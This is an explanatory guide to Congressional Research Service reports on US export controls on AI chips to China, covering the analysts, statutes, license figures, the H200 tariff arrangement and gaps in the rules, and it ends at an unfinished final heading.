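# Congressional Research Service specialists on AI chip export controls and China

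## Who the analysts are and how to use their reports

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is the research staff of the US Congress. It writes reports, legal notes and confidential memoranda for members of both chambers. Since 2018, a few of its specialists have explained how the United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips used for modern artificial intelligence and of the machines that make those chips. The restrictions rest on one main statute, a large body of regulations, and lists that the Commerce Department can revise several times a year. Few lawmakers have time to read the regulations, and the CRS reports summarize them in a few pages.

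Congress set up the service in 1914 as a small reference unit, and in 1970 gave it its present name and a mandate to do its own research. Brudnick (2011), in *The Congressional Research Service and the American Legislative Process*, explains that a legislature wants such a staff because the executive branch often has more information than Congress. If the executive branch controlled what Congress knows, Congress would be independent only in theory. That concern applies closely to export controls, because the department that writes the rules also holds the licensing records.

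### The neutrality rule

CRS analyst Brudnick wrote that the service "makes no legislative or other policy recommendations to Congress." It answers requests from every member, regardless of party or seniority. Federal law partly supports this account, since section 166 of title 2 of the US Code requires CRS to assist committees "without partisan bias." The explicit statement about recommendations is the service's own description of its job.

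Managers have enforced the norm strictly. In 2009, the CRS director fired Morris Davis, a division chief and former Guantanamo prosecutor, after Davis criticized the military commissions in an op-ed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*.

The main Congressional Research Service (CRS) report on chip controls, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (R48642, 2025), shows how the rule affects the writing. In it, Karen Sutter discusses a deal under which the government would take 15% of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China. She tells Congress that it could bar such profit sharing, or that it could permit the Commerce Department to charge fees for approving licenses. These options are nearly opposites, and she does not choose between them.

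Still, someone has to choose which options to list. Sutter reports that some stakeholders want controls removed, but none of the options she sets out would lift a control. Her options include writing existing rules into statute, getting more data from the Commerce Department, and considering whether further controls are necessary. Readers who want a developed argument for loosening controls will have to look elsewhere.

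### The authors

Ian Fergusson, a specialist in international trade and finance, wrote about the export control system as a whole and about relations with Canada. Paul Kerr is a specialist in nonproliferation, the effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) cautioned that controls may fail where foreign suppliers sell the same technology, and may also hurt US firms. The report, published on June 7, 2021, is the latest known under Fergusson's name. It explains how export control works, but it predates the chip rules issued from October 2022 onward.

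Christopher Casey, the third author, is an analyst in international trade and finance. Casey's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) discusses the problem of getting allies to adopt matching controls. Casey was still at CRS on September 22, 2025, when it published *Executive Branch Tariff Actions in the 119th Congress*, a directory of its tariff experts.

The same directory lists Sutter as a specialist in Asian trade and finance and as a contact for both China and Taiwan. She spent 15 years at the CIA as a senior analyst on China, according to a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, she also held investment policy posts at the Treasury and directed strategy and analysis at the Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis.

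The service's attorneys handle questions of legal authority. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Zirpoli and Elsea, 2026) addresses President Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. Christopher Zirpoli also covers tariff law, which is relevant because the payment raises questions of trade law as well as export control.

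### The terms the reports take for granted

CRS analysts define most of their terms in passing or not at all, and they abbreviate heavily. *Dual-use items* are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The *Bureau of Industry and Security* (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for exporting them. These rules, the *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS also chairs the process through which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy give their views.

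An *export license* is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient abroad. BIS normally refuses an application under a *presumption of denial*, while case-by-case review means it weighs each application individually. But BIS stated in October 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room for case-by-case approval.

The *Commerce Control List* covers dual-use items that may need an export license, depending on their destination and why the government controls them. Listed items can often be exported without one. In the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), Sutter and Casey found that 97.9% by value of the listed technology US firms exported to China in 2020 went without a license.

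The *Entity List* names foreign firms and persons whom BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters typically need a license to send them anything that falls under the EAR, including goods that aren't on the Commerce Control List. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US controls to certain goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover chips for the Chinese firm Huawei, so a factory in Taiwan that made them with American tools came under US law.

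If a US company wants to sell an AI processor to a buyer in Shanghai, its lawyers first check whether the chip's performance puts it on the Commerce Control List and whether that listing requires a license for China. Then they check whether the buyer is on the Entity List. If a Taiwanese factory makes a chip to a Chinese firm's design, there may be no American seller, but the foreign direct product rule determines whether the factory needs US government permission.

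In R48642 these terms shrink to EL, CCL and FDPR, and "SME" means semiconductor manufacturing equipment (chipmaking equipment), with no connection to small businesses.

### Document types and public access

The letters at the start of a CRS number show the type of document. R marks a full Report, which can run from several pages to more than a hundred; the August 2025 version of R48642 has nine. IF marks an In Focus, a two-page briefing. LSB marks a Legal Sidebar, which Duke Law's *Sources for CRS Reports* (2019) describes as a brief look at a legal development. Full Reports are much the best for checking claims. The September 2025 version of R48642 has more than sixty footnotes, while the In Focus on export controls and China has none, so it gives readers little help in checking its figures.

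For most of the service's history, members of Congress decided which reports the public saw. P.L. 115-141, an appropriations law of March 23, 2018, changed that by requiring the Library of Congress to run a free public website showing each report's number, release date and status. The trade-law site CustomsMobile reproduces the law's section on CRS as *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports*. The Library's website opened later that year. It began with the long Reports and added the In Focus series in March 2019, according to *More Types of Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports Added to Official Congress.gov* (2019), from the library news site infoDOCKET.

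The law on publishing CRS reports doesn't cover the confidential memoranda that analysts write for individual members, so the public documents are only part of what CRS tells Congress about chips. The law also lets the CRS director remove authors' names before release. If a public copy has no name on it, a library catalog often lists the author.

### Finding, dating and comparing versions

CRS reports are best identified by number, because their titles can be similar and can change. R48642 is *U.S. Export Controls and China: Advanced Semiconductors*, while IF11627, a much older In Focus, is *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Sutter and Casey first issued IF11627 in 2020 under a different title. Readers can search CRS products on Congress.gov by author, date, type and status (Library of Congress, 2025). For reports missing there, the Law Library of Congress' *How can I find CRS reports?* points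 to EveryCRSReport, an independent archive.

It also helps to check a report's date, label and version number. The Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs* defines the labels: "new" means a first publication, "updated" means that some part of the text has been revised, and "archived" means that the document was current when published but hasn't been updated since. In practice, the labels are used more loosely. Version 3 of R48642 is still labeled "new" on its last page. The Congressional Research Service page that lists the versions dates the first three August 22, 2025, and versions 4 and 6 are both dated September 19, 2025. Because versions can share a date, anyone quoting the report should give both the version and the date.

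Two versions of the Congressional Research Service report R48642 show how quickly legislation can change. Version 3, from August, lists H.R. 1316 among the bills before Congress. The bill, which had passed the Senate that month, would require BIS to report to Congress every year on its licensing. The September version drops the bill from the list and adds, in another paragraph, a sentence on P.L. 119-34, a law requiring annual BIS reports. They are the same measure, though Sutter never says so. Someone relying only on the August version would therefore tell a committee that the reporting requirement was still pending. The September version has the law right but doesn't give the bill number, which a reader could use to trace its history.

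Other changes between the two versions are corrections, so an older version can be wrong about past events as well as missing recent ones. The August version describes BIS as restricting China's access to "advanced U.S. AI model weights," the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The September version narrows this to the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. That is a far smaller category, but the rule itself had not changed, since both versions describe the same one from January 2025.

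The next step is to check the footnotes, starting with what kind of source each one cites. When Sutter reports that BIS added 23 Chinese entities to the Entity List in September 2025, her footnote cites the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which settles the matter. Her account of the 15% payment relies on newspaper reports, which are weaker support, and she says the facts are still emerging.

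CRS analysts are supposed to double-check every statement of fact, and CRS describes several further layers of review. Mistakes still get through. In the September version, Sutter says the design-software firm Cadence paid about $213 million in penalties for illegal sales to a Chinese military university, but the Justice Department press release in her footnote has "over $140 million" in its title. The two figures may count different things, so it is worth reading the release before quoting either. The same footnote dates the university's Entity List notice to February 2025, but the notice is in volume 80 of the *Federal Register*, which covers 2015, the year Sutter gives in her text.

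Cross-references need the same care. In September 2025, R48642 still listed IF11627 as a related product. The newest known version of that In Focus is the fifth, dated March 24, 2022. Its last page is labeled "updated," which is accurate but doesn't show whether the paper is current. It came out about seven months before BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China. In it, Sutter and Casey wrote that the 2020 change to the foreign direct product rule restricted Huawei but not other Chinese firms. That was true until October 2022, when BIS extended the rule to the new advanced computing controls. The In Focus is still useful for its account of the 2018 statute and for licensing figures from 2020 and 2021.

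The Congressional Research Service (CRS) still updates some In Focus papers, including *Section 301 and China* (2026), on a trade investigation into China's older-generation chips, which it updated on August 20, 2026. R48642 is now the report to check for updates. CRS was still linking to it from Zirpoli and Elsea's Sidebar in March 2026, but its September 2025 text predates the H200 decision by almost three months, so readers need the Sidebar for that decision.

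## Explaining the export control law and testing the H200 sales against it

The H200 decision rests on ECRA, the 2018 statute, which mostly made an old system permanent. Fergusson and colleagues recount in their 2021 report, R46814, that Congress wrote earlier export control laws with end dates and, from the late 1970s, often let them expire. Presidents kept the controls in force by declaring national emergencies. From 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001, the system ran on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law meant for crises.

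ECRA has no expiration date. It kept the existing regulations in force and gave the Entity List, which dates from 1997, a statutory basis. It also set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Congress lost some regular oversight when the export control law became permanent. Under the 1979 law, the administration had to renew controls based on foreign policy every year and tell Congress what they would achieve, and the Commerce Secretary had to testify about them at least annually. ECRA dropped those requirements, so lawmakers who want to know how BIS uses its powers now have to ask, or pass a law like the 2025 one on annual reporting.

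ECRA's most ambitious new provision required the president to set up a process, led by Commerce, to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. BIS must then require at least a license to send them to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. When the bill was in committee, House Foreign Affairs chairman Edward Royce named artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors as examples of technologies it would cover.

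BIS moved slowly. In 2018 it listed 14 candidate fields, including AI and microprocessors, and industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow. By June 2021 it had controlled software for analyzing geospatial images and a type of rigid-walled chamber for growing biological cultures. It had also adopted several controls agreed with other countries, including one on technology for finishing 5-nanometer wafers. On foundational technologies, it had only asked the public for advice. So when BIS imposed its first broad AI chip controls in October 2022, it had done little on chips in four years of working on this duty.

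### How BIS decides a license

BIS has nine days after registering an application to grant it, deny it, send it back, ask for more information or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats that department as having no objection.

Disagreements go first to an Operating Committee, whose chair the Commerce Secretary selects. The chair alone decides, after considering the departments' recommendations. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The assistant secretaries and the cabinet secretaries each decide by majority vote. The process should take no more than 90 days, although some steps don't count toward that limit and the president has no deadline.

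Before ECRA, Commerce could cast the deciding vote for a license even when other agencies objected, and some observers thought the Defense Department's objections got too little weight. The 2018 law requires a majority of the relevant agencies to approve licenses in a few categories: certain jet engine technology, commercial satellites, and emerging and foundational technology. Labeling a technology "emerging" therefore affects who can approve its export, as well as whether it needs a license.

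### What the license figures count

In 2019, only 0.4% of US exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a license. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year, approved 85.2% of them, returned 13.3% without action and denied about 1.1%. Fergusson and colleagues caution that the denial rate may be low partly because exporters don't apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse.

Congressional Research Service In Focus IF11627, by Sutter and Casey, gives the figures for China in 2020, two years into the new statute. US firms exported $124.6 billion of goods to China that year. Of that, $22.6 billion was on the Commerce Control List, and $478 million of the listed goods needed a license. Goods that needed a license made up just under 0.4% of all US exports to China, about the same share as for US exports to the whole world a year earlier.

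The same paper also gives inconsistent figures for license denials. Sutter and Casey report that BIS reviewed $112 billion in licenses for exports to China in 2020 "and denied 2.2% ($471 million)." But $471 million is about 0.4% of $112 billion, and 2.2% would be nearly $2.5 billion. The two figures are misleading when quoted together without explanation, probably because the percentage counts applications while the dollar figure counts value. If so, the applications BIS denied were mostly small.

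The $112 billion is surprisingly large. It equals 90% of everything the United States sold to China that year, and the figure was $6.9 billion in 2019. Sutter and Casey suggest that the increase might reflect sales to companies on the Entity List, which require licenses even for ordinary goods. Data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021 fit that explanation. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $61.4 billion for suppliers of Huawei and $41.9 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. But a company may ship far less than its license allows, or nothing.

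The same caution applies to the H200. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

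All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to firms on that list. His percentage is right only for approvals. The four companies account for 272,000 approved chips, or 31%, but the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped," as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

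Deliveries began late. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees BIS, told the committee that "very few shipments" had taken place, as Forkast reported. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported this and cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports. If that count is right, most of the stock was probably unsold, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

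Even so, $2.4 billion in one quarter is about five times the value of all control-list goods shipped to China under license in 2020. The approvals show how much BIS was willing to allow, and for a while Beijing restricted the sales more than BIS did.

Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. In response, the department told Reuters that its January 2026 rule puts significant extra security requirements on applicants.

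### How the government collects its 25%

That rule is half of what CRS attorneys Zirpoli and Elsea call the Chips Arrangement. Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed H200 applications for China under a presumption of denial. It now weighs them case by case if the applicant meets the conditions in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). For example, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

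TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip could go straight from there to Shanghai if the rule didn't require testing in the United States. The rule means the chip has to enter the country first, and on January 14, 2026, the president put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and it lets the Commerce Secretary add more exemptions.

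Here is what happens to three chips, each worth $100 at customs:

| Chip | US import tariff | Export license |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Taiwan, tested in the US, sold to China | $25 | Needed |
| Made in Taiwan, used in a US data center | $0 (exempt) | Not needed |
| Made in the US, sold to China | $0 (not an import) | Needed |

The first two chips can be identical and arrive on the same plane. Only the buyer's location distinguishes them. The third is nearly hypothetical as long as TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the legal argument relies heavily on it.

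### Whether the tariff is lawful

Zirpoli and Elsea test the arrangement against two statutes and the Constitution, without deciding whether it is lawful under any of them. They begin with Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that the Commerce Secretary finds to threaten national security. The president can use Section 232 to charge money. The Supreme Court accepted import license fees under it in 1976. In February 2026, the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorize duties.

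The tariff does little to address the problem the Secretary found, which is that the United States can't make enough chips for its own needs and depends on foreign factories. It applies to chips that stop in the country for a test on their way to China, and the exemptions spare most or all of the chips that Americans will use. Zirpoli and Elsea suggest that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs," when under the statute tariffs are supposed to be a means of adjusting imports.

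Defenders can reply that the tariff might still hit some chips that stay in the country. They can also argue that a manufacturer could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which would add to domestic capacity. This is their best argument because it connects the tariff to something the Secretary found, but it is harder to assess because the Secretary's report apparently wasn't public in March 2026. Courts have also usually given presidents some leeway on tariffs, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, may have weakened that practice.

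One of the attorneys' arguments against the tariff is weakened by inconsistent dates. They question whether the arrangement was a response to the Secretary's report, because they say it was first announced four months before the report. But by their own definition the arrangement dates from December 2025, and the proclamation that relies on the report came out on January 14. The four months only make sense if they are counting from the similar 15% deal of August 2025.

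ECRA also provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. Critics read "in connection with" broadly. The tariff and the licensing rule came out within days of each other, cover the same chips and carry out the same announced deal, so critics argue that using a trade law to collect the money shouldn't matter. Supporters answer that the charge is an import tariff, which could apply to chips with no export license and would not apply to a US-made chip that has one.

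ECRA bans fees connected with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. Supporters can point out that a company owes the tariff when it brings chips into the country, whatever BIS decides about its license. But the chips have to undergo testing in the United States to qualify for case-by-case review, so importing them is in effect a step in the application. The critics' argument seems stronger on this point, although Zirpoli and Elsea found no court decision interpreting the ban.

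The most serious problem is the Constitution's Export Clause, which reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Fergusson and colleagues say this is why the United States has always limited exports with bans and quantity limits, and never with duties. The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. It struck down taxes on marine insurance for exports, and it struck down a tax on bills of lading for exported goods because every shipment needs one. But it upheld a general corporate income tax even for a company that mostly exported.

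One argument for the arrangement is that the government collects the money when chips enter the country, and the chips it taxes may not be exactly the same ones that go to China. But the chips enter only because BIS requires a test before they can be exported, so a court could well see the charge as a tax on goods "in course of exportation," which the Supreme Court's cases forbid. The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but the charge has to roughly match the service, and a laboratory test doesn't cost more because the chip is worth more. The administration doesn't appear to have claimed that the 25% is a fee of this kind.

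The Export Clause question matters more than the other two because Congress can't authorize a tax that the clause forbids. If the tariff exceeds the authority in Section 232 or breaks ECRA's ban on fees, Congress can amend those laws.

It would help with all three to know whether anyone has paid the tariff on a chip that stayed in the United States, because the defense depends each time on the possibility that someone might. If customs records contained no such payments, it would be hard to describe the 25% tariff as anything other than a charge for selling to China.

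### Who could sue, and what Congress is doing

A plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a case, which usually comes from having suffered some harm. The companies that pay the tariff are the obvious candidates, but they have little reason to sue because the government could stop granting the licenses if a court threw out the 25%. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement, citing ECRA's ban on fees. They asked for access to company records, so winning wouldn't have ended the tariff.

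Nvidia may be more willing to seek a tariff refund now than when Zirpoli and Elsea wrote. It has stopped shipping and so has less to lose, though it will still need licenses from BIS for other sales. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of its autumn sales, Nvidia paid about $600 million, or less if the value declared at customs was below the sale price. The Sidebar describes the law as of March 23, 2026, and later rulings may have changed it.

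The attorneys conclude that if no one sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the arrangement stands. They point to H.R. 6875, the AI Overwatch Act, which House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast introduced in December 2025. They say the bill would generally bar BIS from licensing certain chips for China unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving the license.

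Press accounts of the bill differ from the attorneys' account on this point. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) says two committees would get 30 days to review licenses and potentially block them, and Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) compares the procedure to the one for arms sales. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the older Congressional Research Service report that preceded R46814, explains that under the arms export law, the executive branch notifies Congress and can then go ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it. If Congress did nothing, the chips could therefore go to China under the press version, but not under the attorneys' version. The text may have changed in committee, so it is worth checking the bill itself before relying on either account.

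The committee approved the bill 42–2 on January 21, 2026, despite opposition from the White House, according to Roll Call (2026). That version also banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. By December the ban had shrunk to 18 months, but it was much more likely to pass. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. The ban targets chips of Blackwell's class, which are a generation ahead of the H200. BIS still licenses H200 sales case by case.

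## Tracking the chip rules and finding their gaps

The H200 policy is one of a long series of chip rules. Karen Sutter tracks these rules in Congressional Research Service report R48642 and describes how companies have got around them. The latest known version of the report is from September 2025. BIS has since written rules for two of the gaps she describes, but it has suspended one of those rules.

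### The sequence of rules

The first Trump administration mostly targeted particular companies. The Biden administration added China-wide controls on certain kinds of chips and machines. The second Trump administration has tightened some controls and loosened others.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, and extended US controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei |
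| October 2022 | Controlled advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, for all of China |
| October 2023 | Changed the chip thresholds to cover models designed for China |
| December 2024 | Controlled high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and added 140 entities to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
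| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| September 2025 | Extended Entity List controls to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change in November |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms |

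High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor very quickly. Some experts think it is one of the main things holding back China's production of AI chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners would not have needed licenses. In most other countries, data centers could get approval in advance, and the rule capped how much computing power each company could place in a country. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule would also have restricted Chinese firms' use of cloud services abroad.

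Sutter writes that the second Trump administration rescinded this rule in 2025. It did so in practice, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on AI model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, the law firm adds, it was unclear whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance were still valid.

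The H20 deal is harder to date from R48642. In her table, Sutter dates BIS's first controls on the chip to May 2025, but the Nvidia securities filing in her footnotes is from April 9. She dates the approval to July in the table and to August in the main text. The headlines she cites suggest that the administration announced the reversal in July and issued the licenses in August.

That summer, BIS also used another chip control to bargain with China. In May it told makers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. Some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for concessions or revenue, pointing out that the United States had refused to negotiate on such terms in the past.

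### Companies that aren't on the list

The Entity List names specific companies, so a restricted company can move part of its business to a firm that BIS hasn't listed. In November 2020, Huawei sold Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly transferred some research teams and design capabilities to Honor. Because BIS never listed Honor, the company could again license technology from US firms. Honor was a budget smartphone brand, as a headline in Sutter's footnotes indicates, though she calls it Huawei's "5G business."

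BIS's September 2025 affiliates rule covered unlisted foreign companies that were at least 50% owned by listed parties. After about six weeks in force, the rule was suspended for a year in exchange for China suspending the rare earth controls it had announced in October, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. This is a clearer case of what the former officials objected to than anything in R48642.

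The one-year suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason. But on the day BIS published it, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US entities for another two months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

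Even if the rule had been in force, it probably wouldn't have covered Honor, because Huawei had sold it. BIS would have needed to list Honor or its new owners. The rule also does nothing about important companies that BIS hasn't listed at all. Sutter gives the example of Changxin, a memory maker that leads China's efforts to develop HBM and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

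When BIS controls chips above a certain performance level, designers know how much performance they have to remove to avoid the controls. In October 2022, BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

A year later BIS rewrote the limits around two other measures. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. *Performance density* is TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer cores than the H100 but uses fast HBM3 memory. The H20 suits inference, which means running an already trained model.

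BIS took about 17 months to control the H20. Nvidia was soon working on a successor, the B30, that would use a different kind of memory because BIS had restricted HBM3. So each new limit worked only until Nvidia finished its next design, and for most of the time between October 2022 and April 2025 the company had a legal AI chip to sell in China. Whether the controls failed depends on how much worse the legal chips were than the restricted ones, and Sutter doesn't compare their performance.

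### Buying ahead, and China's antitrust terms

BIS takes months to write a control, and companies often learn that one is coming. BIS may also issue general licenses that let some sales continue for a while after the control takes effect. Sutter suggests that Chinese firms may use this time to stockpile chips and equipment. This is plausible, but she does not estimate the size of any stockpile.

Chinese antitrust law may help buyers stock up on AI chips. In 2020, China's market regulator set conditions for approving Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. One requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its AI processors. Such conditions can also require a company to treat Chinese customers the same as others and to keep up its supplies to China.

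These conditions let China punish a company for obeying US law, though they can't make an illegal export legal. If BIS bans a chip, Nvidia has to stop selling it to China, and the Chinese regulator can then accuse Nvidia of breaking its promise to supply. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the 2020 terms. Sutter sees this as an attempt to get more advanced chips from the company.

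### What the seller knows

An exporter's liability for where its chips end up often depends on what it knew. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't avoid liability by ignoring warning signs. BIS also publishes "red flags" that oblige a company to ask more questions, but a company that asks and gets believable answers has a defense.

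R48642's best example of a gap is in a footnote. Huawei reportedly used other design firms to order its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule already covered chips made for Huawei, but it did little good if TSMC didn't know who the real customer was. BIS later tightened the checks that chip factories must make. The November 2026 rule goes further by narrowing the ways a factory can show that a chip ordered by certain foreign designers isn't restricted.

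### Renting chips in another country

Sutter lists third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain still open to China, and notes that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule ended the planned controls on it. She gives no example of third-party computing and doesn't explain why it was legal.

The reason is that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud isn't subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results.

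The rules therefore treated owning chips differently from renting them. A seller needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company for its own data center in Malaysia. That requirement dates from 2023, and BIS restated it on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese company, the rental needed no license.

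Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company in this business, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). US authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal all along. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

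President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This fits a July 2025 press report, cited in R48642, that the administration had held back export controls during trade talks. Commerce and the Justice Department replied with a joint statement listing the steps they had taken, including on-site checks with Singapore's police.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

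The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on rented computing in the middle of this dispute. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is unusually explicit that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across a single data center or several linked ones. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, based on Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold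 is roughly 760 H200s.

A data center that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after receiving its chips also needs a license. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, until about February 17, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that centers that don't may "face future export restrictions."

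BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if the transactions are reported, but they are not exempt from the requirement covering Chinese customers.

The new rule closes much of the gap, but it repeats some weaknesses that Sutter found in older ones:

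- It depends on the exporter's knowledge. BIS tries to compensate by requiring thorough checks on who owns the customers.
- It has a numerical limit, so Chinese companies may be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers. That would be a poor way to train one large model, which needs chips that work closely together, but it could be good enough for running a finished one.
- It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS will need some way to check what customers are doing with them.

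BIS will review applications case by case, so Chinese companies may still get permission to rent large amounts. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." The rule doesn't go that far, and its effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

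Congress has a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would extend export controls to remote access itself. Sutter describes it as a bill "to require remote access for export licensed trade," which is close to the opposite. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and as of mid-November, Tang reported only House passage. The BIS rule controls the chips according to how a data center uses them, so it probably doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left the United States. A law would also be harder to undo than a rule like the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned four months after issuing it.

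### Whether to sell at all

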